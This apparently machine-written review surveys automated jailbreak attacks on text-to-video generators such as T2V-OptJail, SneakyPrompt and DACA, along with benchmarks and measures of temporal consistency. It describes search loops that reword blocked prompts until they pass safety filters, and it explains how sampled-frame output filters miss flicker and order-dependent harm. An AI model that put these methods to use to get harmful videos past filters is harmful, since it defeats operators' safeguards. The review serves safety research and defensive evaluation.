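# Temporal consistency as an objective in jailbreak attacks on text-to-video models

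## How attacks on text-to-video systems are built and scored

A text-to-video model generates a short video clip from a written description, called a prompt. Pika, Kling, Luma and Sora are commercial examples, while Open-Sora is free for anyone to download and run. Companies that offer these models refuse to produce pornography, graphic violence and many other kinds of content. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce this content anyway, usually by rewording a request while roughly preserving its meaning.

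Researchers build jailbreaks to find weak points in such systems, and since 2025 they have automated this work for video. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) present *T2V-OptJail*, which they call the first attack to treat the task as an optimisation problem, in which a program tries many wordings and keeps the one with the best score. The score combines three goals. The prompt has to pass the safety filter, the video has to match what the attacker asked for, and the forbidden content has to fill a large share of the frames. The first two goals come from older attacks on image generators. The frame goal is new, and its contribution is much less clear than theirs.

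### From prompt to frames

Most current text-to-video models are diffusion models. A text encoder first turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Generation then starts from random noise, and a neural network guided by the embedding removes a little of the noise at each step until a picture is left. A video generator does this to all the frames of a clip together, rather than to a single picture as an image generator does.

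Peng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Safe Boundaries*, write the process down compactly. Let $z_t$ be a compressed array that stands for all the frames, and let $d$ be the text condition. Each step draws a slightly cleaner array from the distribution

$$p_\theta(z_{t-1} \mid z_t, d),$$

and after the last step a decoder turns $z_0$ into the finished video. The subscript $t$ counts denoising steps, not moments in the film. Every frame is present, as noise, from the start.

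So the frames constrain one another. The steps that form a red balloon in one frame also make one likely in the next, but they don't guarantee that the balloon will last to the end of the clip.

Text-to-video models developed from image generation. *TempQ-Jail* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces their development from image diffusion with an added time axis, to pretrained image models with extra layers for time, to architectures that generate the whole time span in a single pass. It also notes that a model that can sustain a coherent event over many frames can sustain a harmful one.

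### The prompt filter and the output filter

Operators can filter the prompt before generation or the finished video after it. A prompt filter may be a list of banned words, a classifier that works on the text or its embedding, or a language model instructed to refuse certain requests. Peng and colleagues describe a typical output filter, which samples frames from the video, runs an image classifier on each, and rejects the video if any frame is flagged.

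Which of the two filters a service uses makes a visible difference. Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in the first edition of *T2VSafetyBench* that Pika had a prompt filter, Gen2 an output filter, Stable Video Diffusion both and Open-Sora neither. On prompts for pornography, GPT-4 judged 22.3% of Pika's results and 49.2% of Open-Sora's unsafe, against 0.4% for Gen2 and 0.1% for Stable Video Diffusion. They attribute the gap to the output filters, which is plausible, but the four systems also differ in many other ways, and the filters listed are those the products had in 2024. Checking outputs is also slower and more expensive than checking prompts. Deng and Chen (2023) make this point about single images in *Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models*, and a video has many more images to check.

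Developers can also build defenses into the generator by suppressing unsafe concepts during denoising or erasing them from the model's weights. The system then accepts the prompt but returns something harmless, and it can be hard for an outsider to tell whether a defense intervened or the model is unable to generate what the prompt describes.

### Searching for a prompt from outside

Most of this research assumes black-box access. The attacker can submit a prompt, learn whether the system refused it, and watch any resulting video, but cannot see the model's weights, its gradients, or how the filters work. Every attempt takes time and money, and generating a video takes much more of both than generating an image.

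Prompt search under these conditions is a loop. The attacker starts with a target description, a statement of what the video should show that the system would normally block. A language model proposes a rewording, the attacker submits it, and the result is scored. The language model receives the score and proposes another rewording, and this repeats until the score is good enough or the budget runs out. If an operator had banned red balloons, for example, a prompt would score high if it got past the filter and a red balloon appeared in the video. The design of the score matters because the loop does nothing to preserve properties that the score leaves out.

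"A red balloon appeared" has to become a number, and the usual instrument is CLIP, a model that learned from a large set of images with captions to place pictures and texts in one shared space. CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $a$ and $b$ in that space:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

Although the value can in principle reach 1, a good match between a text and a picture scores far lower. Deng and Chen compared 100 harmless prompts with the images that generators made from them and found an average score of 0.274. A score of 0.27 in this literature therefore indicates an ordinary match and does not mean "27% correct".

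CLIP compares a text with a single image, not a whole video. One way around this is to caption the video and compare the caption with the prompt. Liu and colleagues do this with VideoLLaMA2, a video captioning model, and CLIP's text encoder. Because this compares two texts, the 0.274 reference no longer applies. When a filter blocks the prompt or the output, they score an all-black video instead, so their published averages combine how often the attack got past the filters with how closely the videos matched the prompt when it did.

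### What the image attacks optimise

Scoring attacks on both evasion and meaning goes back to image generators. Earlier attacks on text classifiers were designed only to get past the classifier. In *SneakyPrompt*, Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023) recognized that this isn't enough for a generator, because a prompt can pass the filter but produce an image without the forbidden content. They therefore counted an attack as successful only if the prompt passed the filter and the image resembled what the blocked prompt would have produced. SneakyPrompt trains a reinforcement learning agent with one reward for passing the filter and another for CLIP similarity between the generated image and the target description, and searches until the similarity clears a threshold. For an inoffensive demonstration, they added their own filter to DALL·E 2 that banned cats and dogs, then got past it to generate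 images of both.

In DACA, Deng and Chen's method, a language model rewrites a blocked prompt in several stages without querying the target system or optimising a score. Deng and Chen made 3,600 rewordings of 100 blocked prompts, and between 46.8% and 76.6% of these passed DALL·E 3's filter, depending on which language model did the rewriting. This bypass rate counts a prompt as soon as the filter accepts it, and they checked the pictures separately using CLIP similarity. Liu and colleagues later used DACA as one of two baselines for video. Part of any lead their attack has over DACA may come simply from having a feedback loop.

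A third image attack needs a warning about its name. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models*, call their method OptJail. It is a separate piece of work from T2V-OptJail, by different people, and it attacks image generators only. Its objective is the clearest statement of the image approach:

$$\max_{p_{\text{adv}}}\ \cos\bigl(T(p_{\text{tar}}),\, I(M(p_{\text{adv}}))\bigr) \quad \text{such that } p_{\text{adv}} \text{ passes the text filter and } M(p_{\text{adv}}) \text{ the image filter.}$$

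Here $p_{\text{tar}}$ is the target description, $p_{\text{adv}}$ the reworded prompt, $M$ the generator, and $T$ and $I$ are CLIP's text and image encoders. Against ShieldLM-7B, a prompt filter built on a language model, Chen and colleagues report a bypass rate of 99.0%, compared with 8.9% for SneakyPrompt. The CLIP score barely changed, from 0.2637 to 0.2762. By these measures, the newer attack is far better at bypassing the filter and about as good at depicting the target.

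That formula does not include time. An image-style objective scores one picture and ignores everything around it, which is enough when there is only one picture. Fang and colleagues observe that neither the persistence of content nor the high price of each video query was a constraint in the image work.

### The attack success rate

The main metric in most of these papers is the attack success rate. Liu and colleagues define it as the share of all tested prompts that get past the safety filter and produce a video containing unsafe content. A video with only brief unsafe content counts the same as one where such content lasts the whole clip, as long as the judge calls both unsafe.

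Their definition also doesn't require the video to show what the attacker asked for. Fang and colleagues require this even for their ordinary success rate, and their stricter rate also requires persistence over time. Two papers can therefore use the same name for different measures.

A low attack success rate can result from a filter that worked or a generator that was too weak to draw the scene. Open-Sora ships without filters, so Liu and colleagues added some themselves, and their results on that model depend partly on the filters they chose.

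### T2VSafetyBench and its judges

Much of the research on attacking text-to-video models relies on one benchmark, *T2VSafetyBench*, both as a source of malicious prompts and for deciding what counts as unsafe. Miao, Zhu and colleagues published its final edition at NeurIPS in 2024, with 5,151 prompts. They took 2,841 from existing collections of prompts and images, generated 1,558 with GPT-4 and produced 752 with jailbreak methods from the image literature. The first edition had 4,400 prompts in 12 categories, and those numbers still circulate. Liu and colleagues test on 700 of the benchmark's prompts, 50 from each of 14 categories. Newer benchmarks cover other kinds of input. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026), for instance, has 392 pairs of a text prompt and a starting frame.

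Eleven of the 14 categories would make sense for a still image, among them gore, public figures and copyright. The other three exist only in video:

- **Sequential action**: each frame of an action is harmless by itself, and the sequence is not.
- **Dynamic variation**: unsafe content emerges as one thing gradually turns into another.
- **Coherent context**: the harm comes from linking elements that appear at different times, such as successive pieces of a subtitle.

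All three concern harm that no single frame contains. No category measures how long visibly harmful content stays on screen.

To judge a video, Miao and colleagues sample one frame per second and give the frames to GPT-4o with the original prompt and a definition of the unsafe category. GPT-4o returns a score between 0% and 100%, and a video that scores above 50% counts as unsafe. Sixty volunteers also judge the full videos, with at least three watching each clip.

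One frame per second is a sparse sample. The Pika clips in the first edition lasted 3 seconds at 24 frames per second, so an automatic judge would receive about three of 72 frames. Miao and colleagues defend the rate by arguing that existing models produce only gradual, subtle changes and by citing the agreement between GPT-4o and the volunteers. The first argument was about the generators of 2024. The agreement holds up reasonably well on average, with a correlation of 0.775 across nine models, but the two lowest correlations among the 14 categories are for those about time: 0.702 for dynamic variation and 0.627 for coherent context.

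The errors also run in both directions. For coherent context, GPT-4o found more unsafe videos than the volunteers did on all nine models; on Pika, the rates were 43.1% and 18.1%. For dynamic variation, it found fewer than they did on Pika (57.1% against 77.1%) but many more on Open-Sora-Plan, another open model (45.7% against 17.1%). No fixed correction would repair the automatic scores in these categories. Miao and colleagues attribute the discrepancy in coherent context to GPT-4's limited grasp of how elements connect over time. Seeing the original prompt might also contribute, since a judge who knows what a clip is supposed to show can find it there too easily.

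## What temporal consistency can mean

GPT-4o and human viewers agreed least about clips whose harm depends on time. Papers also differ on what it means for a video to be consistent over time. *Matrix-Game* (2025), which presents a model for interactive virtual worlds, uses "temporal consistency" to mean the average similarity of neighbouring frames. Peng and colleagues use the phrase for the generator's tendency to make each frame follow coherently from the last. Liu and colleagues write about strengthening the "temporal persistence" of unsafe content, although their frame term measures only a share of frames.

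Temporal consistency can mean any of four properties. Smoothness means consecutive frames look similar. Frame occupancy is the share of frames that show the target content. Persistence means the target content stays on screen without a break for a stated length of time. Event coherence means the frames together show one recognisable action in the right order. Persistence guarantees a minimum occupancy. For example, content that stays on screen for eight consecutive frames of a 16-frame clip occupies at least half of it. Otherwise, a clip can have any one of these properties without the others.

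### Occupancy and persistence

Both properties start from a yes-or-no label for each frame. Khare, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Specification Guidance for Text-to-Video Generation*, use such labels to state exactly when something should be visible in a video. Let $y_t = 1$ if frame $t$ shows a red balloon and $y_t = 0$ if it doesn't. For a clip of $T$ frames,

$$\text{occupancy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t, \qquad \text{switches} = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \lvert y_t - y_{t-1}\rvert.$$

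A clip's longest run is the largest number of consecutive frames with $y_t = 1$. The clip is persistent for $k$ frames if its longest run is at least $k$.

Two 16-frame clips that each show the balloon in eight frames both have an occupancy of 0.5, even if thealigned frames differ. In clip A the balloon appears in frames 1 to 8, and in clip B it appears in every second frame. The longest run is 8 frames in clip A and 1 in clip B, and the balloon appears or disappears once in clip A and 15 times in clip B. A score based only on occupancy would be the same for both clips.

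Khare and colleagues borrow a notation from temporal logic in which persistence is easy to write. $\mathbf{G}$ stands for "always" and $\mathbf{F}$ for "eventually", each over an interval given as a fraction of the clip's length. A balloon that stays for eight of 16 frames satisfies

$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,\,8/15]}\;\mathbf{G}_{[0,\,7/15]}\;\text{balloon},$$

or in words: starting from one of the first nine frames, the balloon is there and remains for the next seven. Clip A meets this condition and clip B doesn't. The required length is a choice, and it makes more sense in seconds than in frames. Eight frames last a third of a second at 24 frames per second and a full second at eight.

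Occupancy as a measure predates the attacks on video models. *VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark with 16 measures of video quality, includes one called "object class". An object detector searches every frame for the thing named in the prompt, and the score is the proportion of frames in which it finds it. The order of those frames doesn't affect the score, but the measure is a reasonable way to check whether a generator drew the right object, which is all Huang and colleagues wanted from it.

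### Smoothness

VBench has several measures of smoothness, and none of them requires the target content to be present. The simplest is temporal flickering, which compares the brightness of each pixel in neighbouring frames. For one clip with frames $f_1,\dots,f_T$ it comes to

$$1 - \frac{1}{255\,(T-1)}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \mathrm{MAE}(f_t, f_{t+1}),$$

where MAE is the mean absolute difference over all pixels and 255 is the largest possible difference. Huang and colleagues designed it to catch small defects such as shimmering detail, and they apply it only to scenes in which nothing is supposed to move. Content that repeatedly comes and goes is a different kind of flicker.

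Subject consistency compares features of whole frames. Let $d_t$ be the features that the image model DINO extracts from frame $t$, scaled to unit length. The score is

$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\frac{1}{2}\bigl(\langle d_1, d_t\rangle + \langle d_{t-1}, d_t\rangle\bigr),$$

so every frame is compared with the opening frame and with its predecessor. DINO's features are sensitive to the identity of a particular cow or car, not just to its type. A similar measure with CLIP features covers the background. For motion, Huang and colleagues drop every other frame, let an interpolation model reconstruct the missing ones, and check how far the reconstructions are from the originals.

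In a third clip, C, the balloon slowly becomes a lamp. To compare the three clips numerically, we assume that nothing else moves, that the balloon covers a tenth of the picture, and that its appearance or disappearance changes those pixels by 100 brightness levels. We also assume that a frame with the balloon and one without it have a feature similarity of 0.8. In clip C, the same total change in brightness is spread evenly over the clip, similarity to the first frame falls steadily to 0.8, and a classifier stops recognising a balloon after frame 8. An empty scene serves as a comparison.

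| Measure | Clip A: first half | Clip B: every second frame | Clip C: becomes a lamp | Empty scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame occupancy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Longest run | 8 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Switches | 1 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Temporal flickering (higher is steadier) | 0.997 | 0.961 | 0.997 | 1 |
| Subject consistency | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Similarity of neighbouring frames | 0.99 | 0.80 | about 1 | 1 |

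The empty scene gets the best value on every measure of smoothness. In practice, Huang and colleagues found that some generators produced nearly motionless clips even when the prompt described movement, which gave them an advantage on the temporal measures. They therefore added a measure of how many clips contain motion. On prompts that call for motion, CogVideo produced a moving clip 42% of the time and VideoCrafter 90%. An attack score that rewarded smoothness alone would steer the search towards still clips, whether or not they showed the target content.

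Clip B scores 0.961 for temporal flickering, even though its balloon appears or disappears at every step, because most of the picture never changes. Clips A and C tie on that measure because the formula adds up all the changes in brightness, so one large jump counts as much as 15 small steps with the same total.

Drift scores highest when the metric compares only neighbouring frames, as in *Matrix-Game*. No step in clip C is large, so it scores as almost perfectly consistent even though it ends with a lamp. VBench's comparison with the opening frame lowers clip C's score, but with these numbers the clip still scores slightly higher than clip A.

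The labels also capture drift poorly. Clips A and C have identical labels even though the balloon vanishes in one and turns into something else in the other. A more lenient classifier might label the half-changed object as a balloon up to frame 11, which would raise clip C's occupancy to 0.69 for the same video. The classifier's strictness hardly matters for clips A and B, since each frame either has a balloon or doesn't.

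Whether drift is a fault depends on the prompt. If the prompt asks for a balloon that turns into a lamp, the change is correct. *TPD* (2026) presents a method for helping clips move on from their opening scene. The method reduced the share of clips in which the later part of the prompt never appeared from 49.5% to 32.3%. Subject and background consistency scores are higher when frames stay the same, so they put this method at a disadvantage for producing more of the requested changes.

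*VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark's successor, describes what the first version tested as "superficial faithfulness" and reports that leading generators were already approaching saturation on many aspects of it. Its 18 new measures include whether a person keeps the same face and clothes throughout a clip. Others check whether a change requested in the prompt takes place. If the prompt asks for a red balloon that turns blue, the clip passes only if a video language model confirms that the balloon is red at the start, that it is blue at the end, and that its color changed. The third check is needed because a clip could show two balloons instead.

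### Event coherence

A balloon that bursts should be whole first and in scraps afterwards. Khare and colleagues' notation has an "until" operator for such cases:

$$\text{balloon}\;\mathbf{U}\;\text{burst}$$

means that the balloon remains in view until the burst, and that the burst does happen. A clip that opens with scraps and ends with a whole balloon fails this condition. It may nevertheless be smooth, and it may have the same occupancy as the correct version.

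Generators often fail to meet conditions of this kind. Khare and colleagues wrote 220 prompts in 11 categories, with requirements such as one object appearing before another or a change happening in the second half of a clip. Five open models met the requirements in only 8.6% to 35.9% of cases, or 26.8% to 46.8% with the paper's proposed guidance method. Because the prompts were designed to test timing, the models would probably do better on ordinary requests. Even so, these rates are far below the near-maximum scores for smoothness, which suggests that a generator that rarely produces a visible jump can still get the order of events wrong.

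Labels in the right order don't guarantee a coherent event. For example, the balloon in view may not be the one that bursts, and the scraps may not come from any balloon. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues have a video language model describe the actions in order and a second language model compare the description with the prompt. This comes closer to what a viewer does, but the result depends on how well the first model follows events over time.

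*SLVMEval* (2026) offers a way to test such judges on long videos. One test moves five consecutive clips to random positions, which breaks the order of events, and another deletes five clips. Moving the clips leaves occupancy unchanged, because every frame is still there. A judge that detects only the deletions is responding to missing content, not to order.

### Where the definitions come under strain

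Some events are short. If a balloon bursts in two consecutive frames out of 16, the burst has an occupancy of 0.125 and a longest run of 2. A rule requiring eight consecutive frames would exclude the clip, even though it shows what the prompt described. A search that rewarded occupancy would favor a slow-motion burst over an ordinary one. For such targets, the required duration must either fit the event or be dropped.

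Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TrajShield*, a defense that analyses a prompt before any video exists, define risk in a way that avoids the problem. They consider every continuous stretch of a clip and call the whole clip unsafe if any stretch is:

$$R_{\text{dyn}}(V) = \max_{1 \le t_1 \le t_2 \le T} S_{\text{dyn}}(v_{t_1:t_2}).$$

$S_{\text{dyn}}$ is 1 for an unsafe stretch of frames and 0 otherwise. A 16-frame clip has 136 possible stretches, and the formula takes the maximum over them, not the average, so a two-frame unsafe burst counts in full. But a single false alarm also marks the whole clip as unsafe. A defender may accept that, but if the formula were used as an attack score, a clip with a brief glimpse of the target content would score the same as a clip full of it.

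Persistence is harder to apply to flashing. *VMDT* (2025), a benchmark of the trustworthiness of video models, covers rapid flashing that could trigger photosensitive epilepsy and that no still frame reveals. At 24 frames per second, the balloon in clip B would flash 12 times a second. The switching causes the harm in such videos, so a rule that requires unbroken content would exclude the dangerous clips.

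Cuts between shots cause a different problem for the eight-frame rule. Suppose the balloon appears in frames 1 to 6, the video cuts to a child's face for four frames, then cuts back to the balloon for frames 11 to 16. Occupancy is 0.75, higher than in clip A, but the longest run is only six frames. The rule therefore accepts clip A and rejects this clip, although most viewers would assume that the balloon had been there all along.

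Measures of smoothness also handle cuts poorly. *World Consistency Score* (2025) proposes a flicker penalty that discounts ordinary movement and counts the remaining pixel changes. It assumes one continuous scene and acknowledges that a deliberate cut might incur the penalty. *LoCoT2V-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for longer videos, handles characters more sensibly by comparing each character's confirmed appearances with one another, wherever they occur. A character can therefore leave the screen and return without lowering the video's score.

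A persistence measure can ignore short gaps, but it needs a further condition, such as a minimum length for each appearance or a limit on the number of gaps. Ignoring gaps of up to four frames would fix the problem with the clip with the child, but it would also turn clip B into a single run of 15 frames, since each of its gaps lasts only one frame.

The most difficult case is an act that exists only in the order of the frames. A balloon that inflates and one that deflates can pass through the same pictures in opposite order. If an operator banned deflating balloons, no single picture would break the rule. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, define this kind of harm exactly. Let $h(V;c)$ be the degree to which a clip $V$ shows a harmful act $c$ when someone watches it in order, and let $V_\pi$ be the same clip with its frames rearranged. The harm is order-dependent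 if some rearrangement gives

$$h(V;c) \neq h(V_\pi;c).$$

They then prove that a check which ignores frame order must return the same result for a clip and its rearranged version. For example, if a check scores each frame separately and takes the highest score, rearranging the frames doesn't change the result.

Occupancy ignores order and has the same limitation. Persistence depends on the order of the labels, so rearranging the frames of clip A can shorten its longest run, but it has the limitation too. If a classifier finds nothing wrong with any of the 16 frames, every label is 0, and occupancy, longest run and switches are all zero in any order. Only a measure of event coherence, which evaluates frames in relation to each other, can detect the act.

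Viewers respond to the order of frames. Cao and colleagues showed 110 people clips that had passed a filter based on sampled frames. They would have blocked 70.6% of these clips, compared with 16.0% of the same clips with their frames shuffled and 5.0% of harmless control clips. Some of the clips contained an unsafe frame that the filter had not sampled, but shuffling keeps those frames, so they alone can't explain the drop. A shuffled video is also harder to follow, so part of the drop may reflect confusion rather than a judgment that the harm was gone.

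### Rewarding consistency and exploiting it

An attack can involve temporal consistency in two ways. It can reward consistency by scoring finished clips higher when the target content appears in many frames or stays on screen for long. Or it can exploit consistency by leaving part of the prompt open and relying on the generator's tendency to complete a plausible sequence. An attack of the second kind doesn't have to measure consistency.

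Four recent attacks mainly exploit temporal consistency. SceneSplit, from *Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy* (2025; ICLR 2026), uses scenes that seem harmless individually but together tell a harmful story. *Two Frames Matter* (Chen, Ying et al., 2026) reports that generators fill in unspecified stretches of a clip, sometimes with harmful content. *Between Safe Boundaries* (Peng et al.) treats the generator's tendency to produce a coherent sequence as a weakness in itself. *TempJail* (Lu, Li et al., 2026) extends the idea to image-to-video models, where unsafe meaning can emerge from the way frames combine over time.

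The tendency can cause harm even without an attacker. Zou and colleagues point out that a prompt about an argument may lead to a clip that ends in a fight, because escalation is a plausible way for the scene to continue. In 2024, Miao and colleagues noticed that Pika handled continuous actions and changes better than its competitors, which made it riskier in the categories about time. Better generators may therefore be easier to exploit in this way, whatever score an attacker uses.

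High success rates for attacks that exploit consistency are not evidence that a frame term helps a prompt search. The two approaches can even conflict. For example, if unwanted content appears only in frames 6 to 11 of a 16-frame clip, its occupancy is 0.375, and a score based on occupancy would rank that clip below clip A.

Lu and colleagues criticise earlier attacks, including T2V-OptJail, for targeting static harmful content in only a few frames. The "few frames" criticism fits T2V-OptJail poorly, since its score favours clips in which many frames match the target description. They are right about static content, because if frames are scored one at a time and the results added up, a single picture of a balloon held for all 16 frames would get full marks.

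## Why judging a single image can miss flicker and drift

An attack borrowed from image generators has to treat a video as an image, either scoring one frame or checking several and counting a match in any of them. Liu and colleagues list duration among the problems that set video apart, because unsafe content that appears in only a small share of the frames passes quickly during playback, so the clip has less impact.

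An image-style objective scores only one frame, but frames of the same clip can differ in content. A search using this objective cannot distinguish between prompts with the same score, so the winning prompts may produce target content that flickers, drifts or appears only briefly.

A search that scores only one frame of each clip can't distinguish between prompts whose scores are equal, even if the rest of their clips differ. Suppose one prompt produces a red balloon in all 16 frames of a clip and another produces it only in the first. If the attacker scores the first frame, the prompts tie, and the search chooses between them for a reason unrelated to duration, such as which one it tried first. An attack like SneakyPrompt stops as soon as an image clears its similarity threshold, so it might never reach the prompt that keeps the balloon in every frame.

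Only data from video generators can show whether the frames of one clip differ in content and how large the problem is. The argument establishes that fleeting content can win, but it doesn't establish that this usually happens, because nothing in it makes the search prefer a brief balloon to a lasting one.

### Checking several frames

Looking at more frames doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a score samples $k$ frames independently at random and asks whether any of them shows the balloon. If the balloon's occupancy is $q$, one sampled frame misses it with probability $1-q$, and all $k$ miss it with probability $(1-q)^k$. The expected score is therefore

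$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

| Occupancy | One random frame | Any of 3 frames | Any of 8 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.996 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.999 | about 1 |

With eight frames, a clip that shows the balloon 30% of the time scores 0.94. A clip that shows it 90% of the time scores only 0.06 higher, so the score does little to steer the search toward clips where the balloon lasts longer.

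A single random frame does better on average, since its expected score equals the occupancy, but the score is noisy. If the search compares one random frame from the 30% clip with one from the 90% clip, the two tie 34% of the time and the 30% clip wins 3% of the time. Extracting frames takes almost no computation once the video exists, so an attacker could average over many of them. The blind spot comes more from accepting any match, or from always looking at the same frame, than from the number of frames.

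The score then barely changes the proportion of brief matches that the generator produces. Suppose half of the prompts that pass the filter give an occupancy of 0.3 and half give 0.9, and the search accepts any prompt with a match among eight frames. The low-occupancy prompts make up 48.5% of those accepted. If they are only 5% of the candidates, they make up 4.7% of those accepted.

Real judges often space their frames evenly, which makes the problem slightly worse. If a judge inspects every tenth frame of an 80-frame clip, from frame 5 to frame 75, any unbroken appearance of ten frames will include one of them. An occupancy of 0.125 is then enough for a full score, whereas it would score 0.66 under random sampling. Even spacing can also hide flicker completely. If the balloon appears only in odd-numbered frames, all eight samples show it and the clip looks steady.

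An any-match score also misses drift. Clip C from the previous section, in which the balloon slowly becomes a lamp, passes if any sampled frame comes from its first half. T2V-OptJail's frame term instead scores the share of matching frames, which reflects occupancy but not the order of the frames.

*TPD* reports a case in which an average over frames misses a failure that happens over time. Its prompts describe a scene in which something new occurs later on, such as a wave washing away a sandcastle. Strengthening prompt guidance on the model Mochi barely changed the average CLIP similarity between the sampled frames and the full prompt (0.3019 against 0.3017), but the share of clips in which the later event never appeared rose from 49.5% to 52.8%. A search guided by that similarity would not have been steered away from the change.

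### The attention explanation

Liu and colleagues also suggest why content would be confined to certain frames. In many generators, text influences the video through cross-attention. Each position in the video assigns a weight to every word of the prompt, the weights add up to 1, and words with larger weights have more influence there. Let $A_{t,i}$ be the weight that frame $t$ gives to word $i$ of an $n$-word prompt. The claim is that for certain frames there is a set of words $S_t$ with

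$$|S_t| \ll n \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{i \in S_t} A_{t,i} \approx 1.$$

A few words in the prompt get nearly all of a frame's attention. If those words describe the target, the frame is likely to show it. For a prompt about a red balloon over a quiet street, frames with most of their attention on "balloon" would show the balloon, and frames with most of it on "street" might not.

The paper introduces this claim with "we observe", but its main text reports no measurement. It doesn't specify the model, the number of prompts, the layers or the denoising steps examined, or how small the set of words has to be. Pika, Luma and Kling don't expose their attention weights, so an outsider could check the claim only on an open model such as Open-Sora.

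The reasoning also has a gap, because concentrated attention doesn't by itself make content fleeting. If attention concentrates on "red balloon" in every frame, the balloon stays for the whole clip. The explanation works only if the words that get the most attention change from frame to frame, which the formula allows but doesn't require.

Later work partly supports the idea. In *FAST-AR*, Samuel, Tzachor and colleagues (2026) tried to speed up generation by skipping prompt words that a frame hardly uses. On Rolling-Forcing, a model that generates long videos piece by piece, they computed as little as 33% of the comparisons between video and prompt and kept up to 94% of the attention. In one prompt, a van passes in front of a cat, which has turned into a dog by the time the van is gone. Attention was strong on "cat" early on, on "van" while the van blocked the view, and on "dog" afterwards.

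The favored words do change over time in that example, but the prompt asked for the change, so the example doesn't show whether attention shifts when a prompt describes one lasting thing. A third of a long prompt is also more than a handful of words. Samuel and colleagues used such shortcuts only in the roughly 70% of the model's blocks where attention was already sparse, and not during the first 30% of denoising steps.

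*TempoControl* (Schiber, Lindenbaum and Schwartz, 2025) comes closer to testing cause and effect. During the first five denoising steps, the method adjusts the unfinished video so that a word's attention follows a chosen pattern over time, for example low in the first half and high in the second. The researchers tested it with 80 kinds of everyday object on the smaller version of Wan 2.1, an open model. An object detector found the objects present or absent at the right times in 83.6% of cases, compared with 63.9% when the prompt alone specified the timing.

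Adjusting the unfinished video changes more than attention, but the result still suggests that attention is related to when things appear. The relationship is imperfect, since some words that had no visible effect at first still had none, and Schiber and colleagues found it difficult to suppress an object completely. They also excluded the first frame from their calculations because its attention values didn't reliably reflect what it showed.

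By their account, Wan 2.1 works on a compressed video with fewer time steps than the finished clip has frames, so attention can differ between groups of frames but not within a group. Differences in attention could therefore explain a balloon that is missing for a stretch of the clip, but they are a poor explanation for one that appears only in every second frame.

Developers who try to put several events into one clip tend to complain of the reverse problem. According to *SwitchCraft* (2026), current models share attention across all frames, so a word meant for one event can affect every moment of the video. *Prompt Relay* (2026) adds that concepts may compete for influence over the same part of the video. If so, a target word could just as well spread through the whole clip as stay confined to a few frames, and which happens may depend on the rest of the prompt.

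The formula doesn't fit every model. *Anti-Prompt* (2026) explains that video and text share a single set of attention weights in CogVideoX. Part of each frame's attention goes to other parts of the video, so the weights on the prompt words may add up to much less than 1. Fang and colleagues tested the persistence of harmful content on CogVideoX-5B, so their persistence results on that model can't count as evidence for the formula as written.

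### Whether clips keep to their prompts

The content could still be fleeting even if the attention explanation is wrong. A more direct approach is to check how well a clip matches its prompt from beginning to end.

Huang, Kou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantically Aligned KV Cache Compression for Efficient Agentic Autoregressive Video Generation* that when a model generates a video in successive chunks, early errors can carry over into later ones. A score based on the first frame could then be too high for the rest of the clip. But these errors would look like drift rather than flicker.

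The clips in *TPD* have the opposite fault, since the opening scene lasts too long. HunyuanVideo missed the later event in 55.5% of its clips and CogVideoX in 68.8%, both even more often than Mochi. The prompts were deliberately hard, each pairing a scene that models readily generate with an event that has to interrupt it. In most failures, the later frames repeated the opening with little change. *TPD* attributes this to the opening scene capturing the model's attention over the whole clip, again without reporting attention measurements in the main text.

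If the target content belongs to the opening scene, the model's tendency to preserve that scene makes the content last, so the first frame is a good guide to the others. But if the content is supposed to appear later, the first frame doesn't show whether it will.

Rapid flicker looks less likely than content that occupies one stretch of a clip or changes into something else. The three models in *TPD* scored between 0.986 and 0.991 on VBench's measure of temporal flickering, while the flashing balloon clip (clip B in the previous section) scores 0.961. The models' scores are averages over harmless prompts, so they can't rule out an occasional flashing clip, but large objects that constantly come and go can't have been common.

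Measurements of flicker depend heavily on the object detector. Schiber and colleagues ran two detectors on the same set of Wan 2.1 clips, in which two objects were supposed to be visible throughout, and got scores of 74.1% and 61.5%. Missed detections can look exactly like flicker. If a detector has a 5% chance of missing a plainly visible balloon in each frame, independently of the other frames, it will find the balloon in all 16 frames of a steady clip only 44% of the time. More than half of such clips will therefore seem to have a gap.

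### Other reasons an image attack fails on video

Image attacks do poorly on video. Liu and colleagues report that DACA, an attack they took from image generators, had success rates from 7.3% on Kling to 22.3% on Open-Sora, as scored by an automatic judge. The attack's neglect of time would explain these low rates only if the judge missed short-lived content, because the ordinary attack success rate counts content that appears only briefly.

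An attack can also fail earlier, because the filter blocks the prompt, the video is harmless, or the video is unsafe in a way that has little to do with what the attacker wanted. Liu and colleagues don't say how often DACA failed in each of these ways.

Fang and colleagues partly break down why attack queries fail. In their experiments on CogVideoX-5B, 72.7% of queries from DACA, an attack from the image literature, got past the prompt filter but produced a video without the target content. Their published success rates and query counts imply that roughly 10% of the queries met every criterion for success, including persistence. That leaves at most 18% for blocked prompts, lost intent and content that didn't last, combined. Harmless videos were by far the most common failure, and they were also common with three attacks designed for video, where the corresponding shares ranged from 83.7%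 to 88.5%.

Some of those videos may have been recorded as harmless because a judge missed harmful content that appeared only briefly. This seems unlikely to explain most of them, since the clips are only 17 frames long, but the published breakdown can't rule it out.

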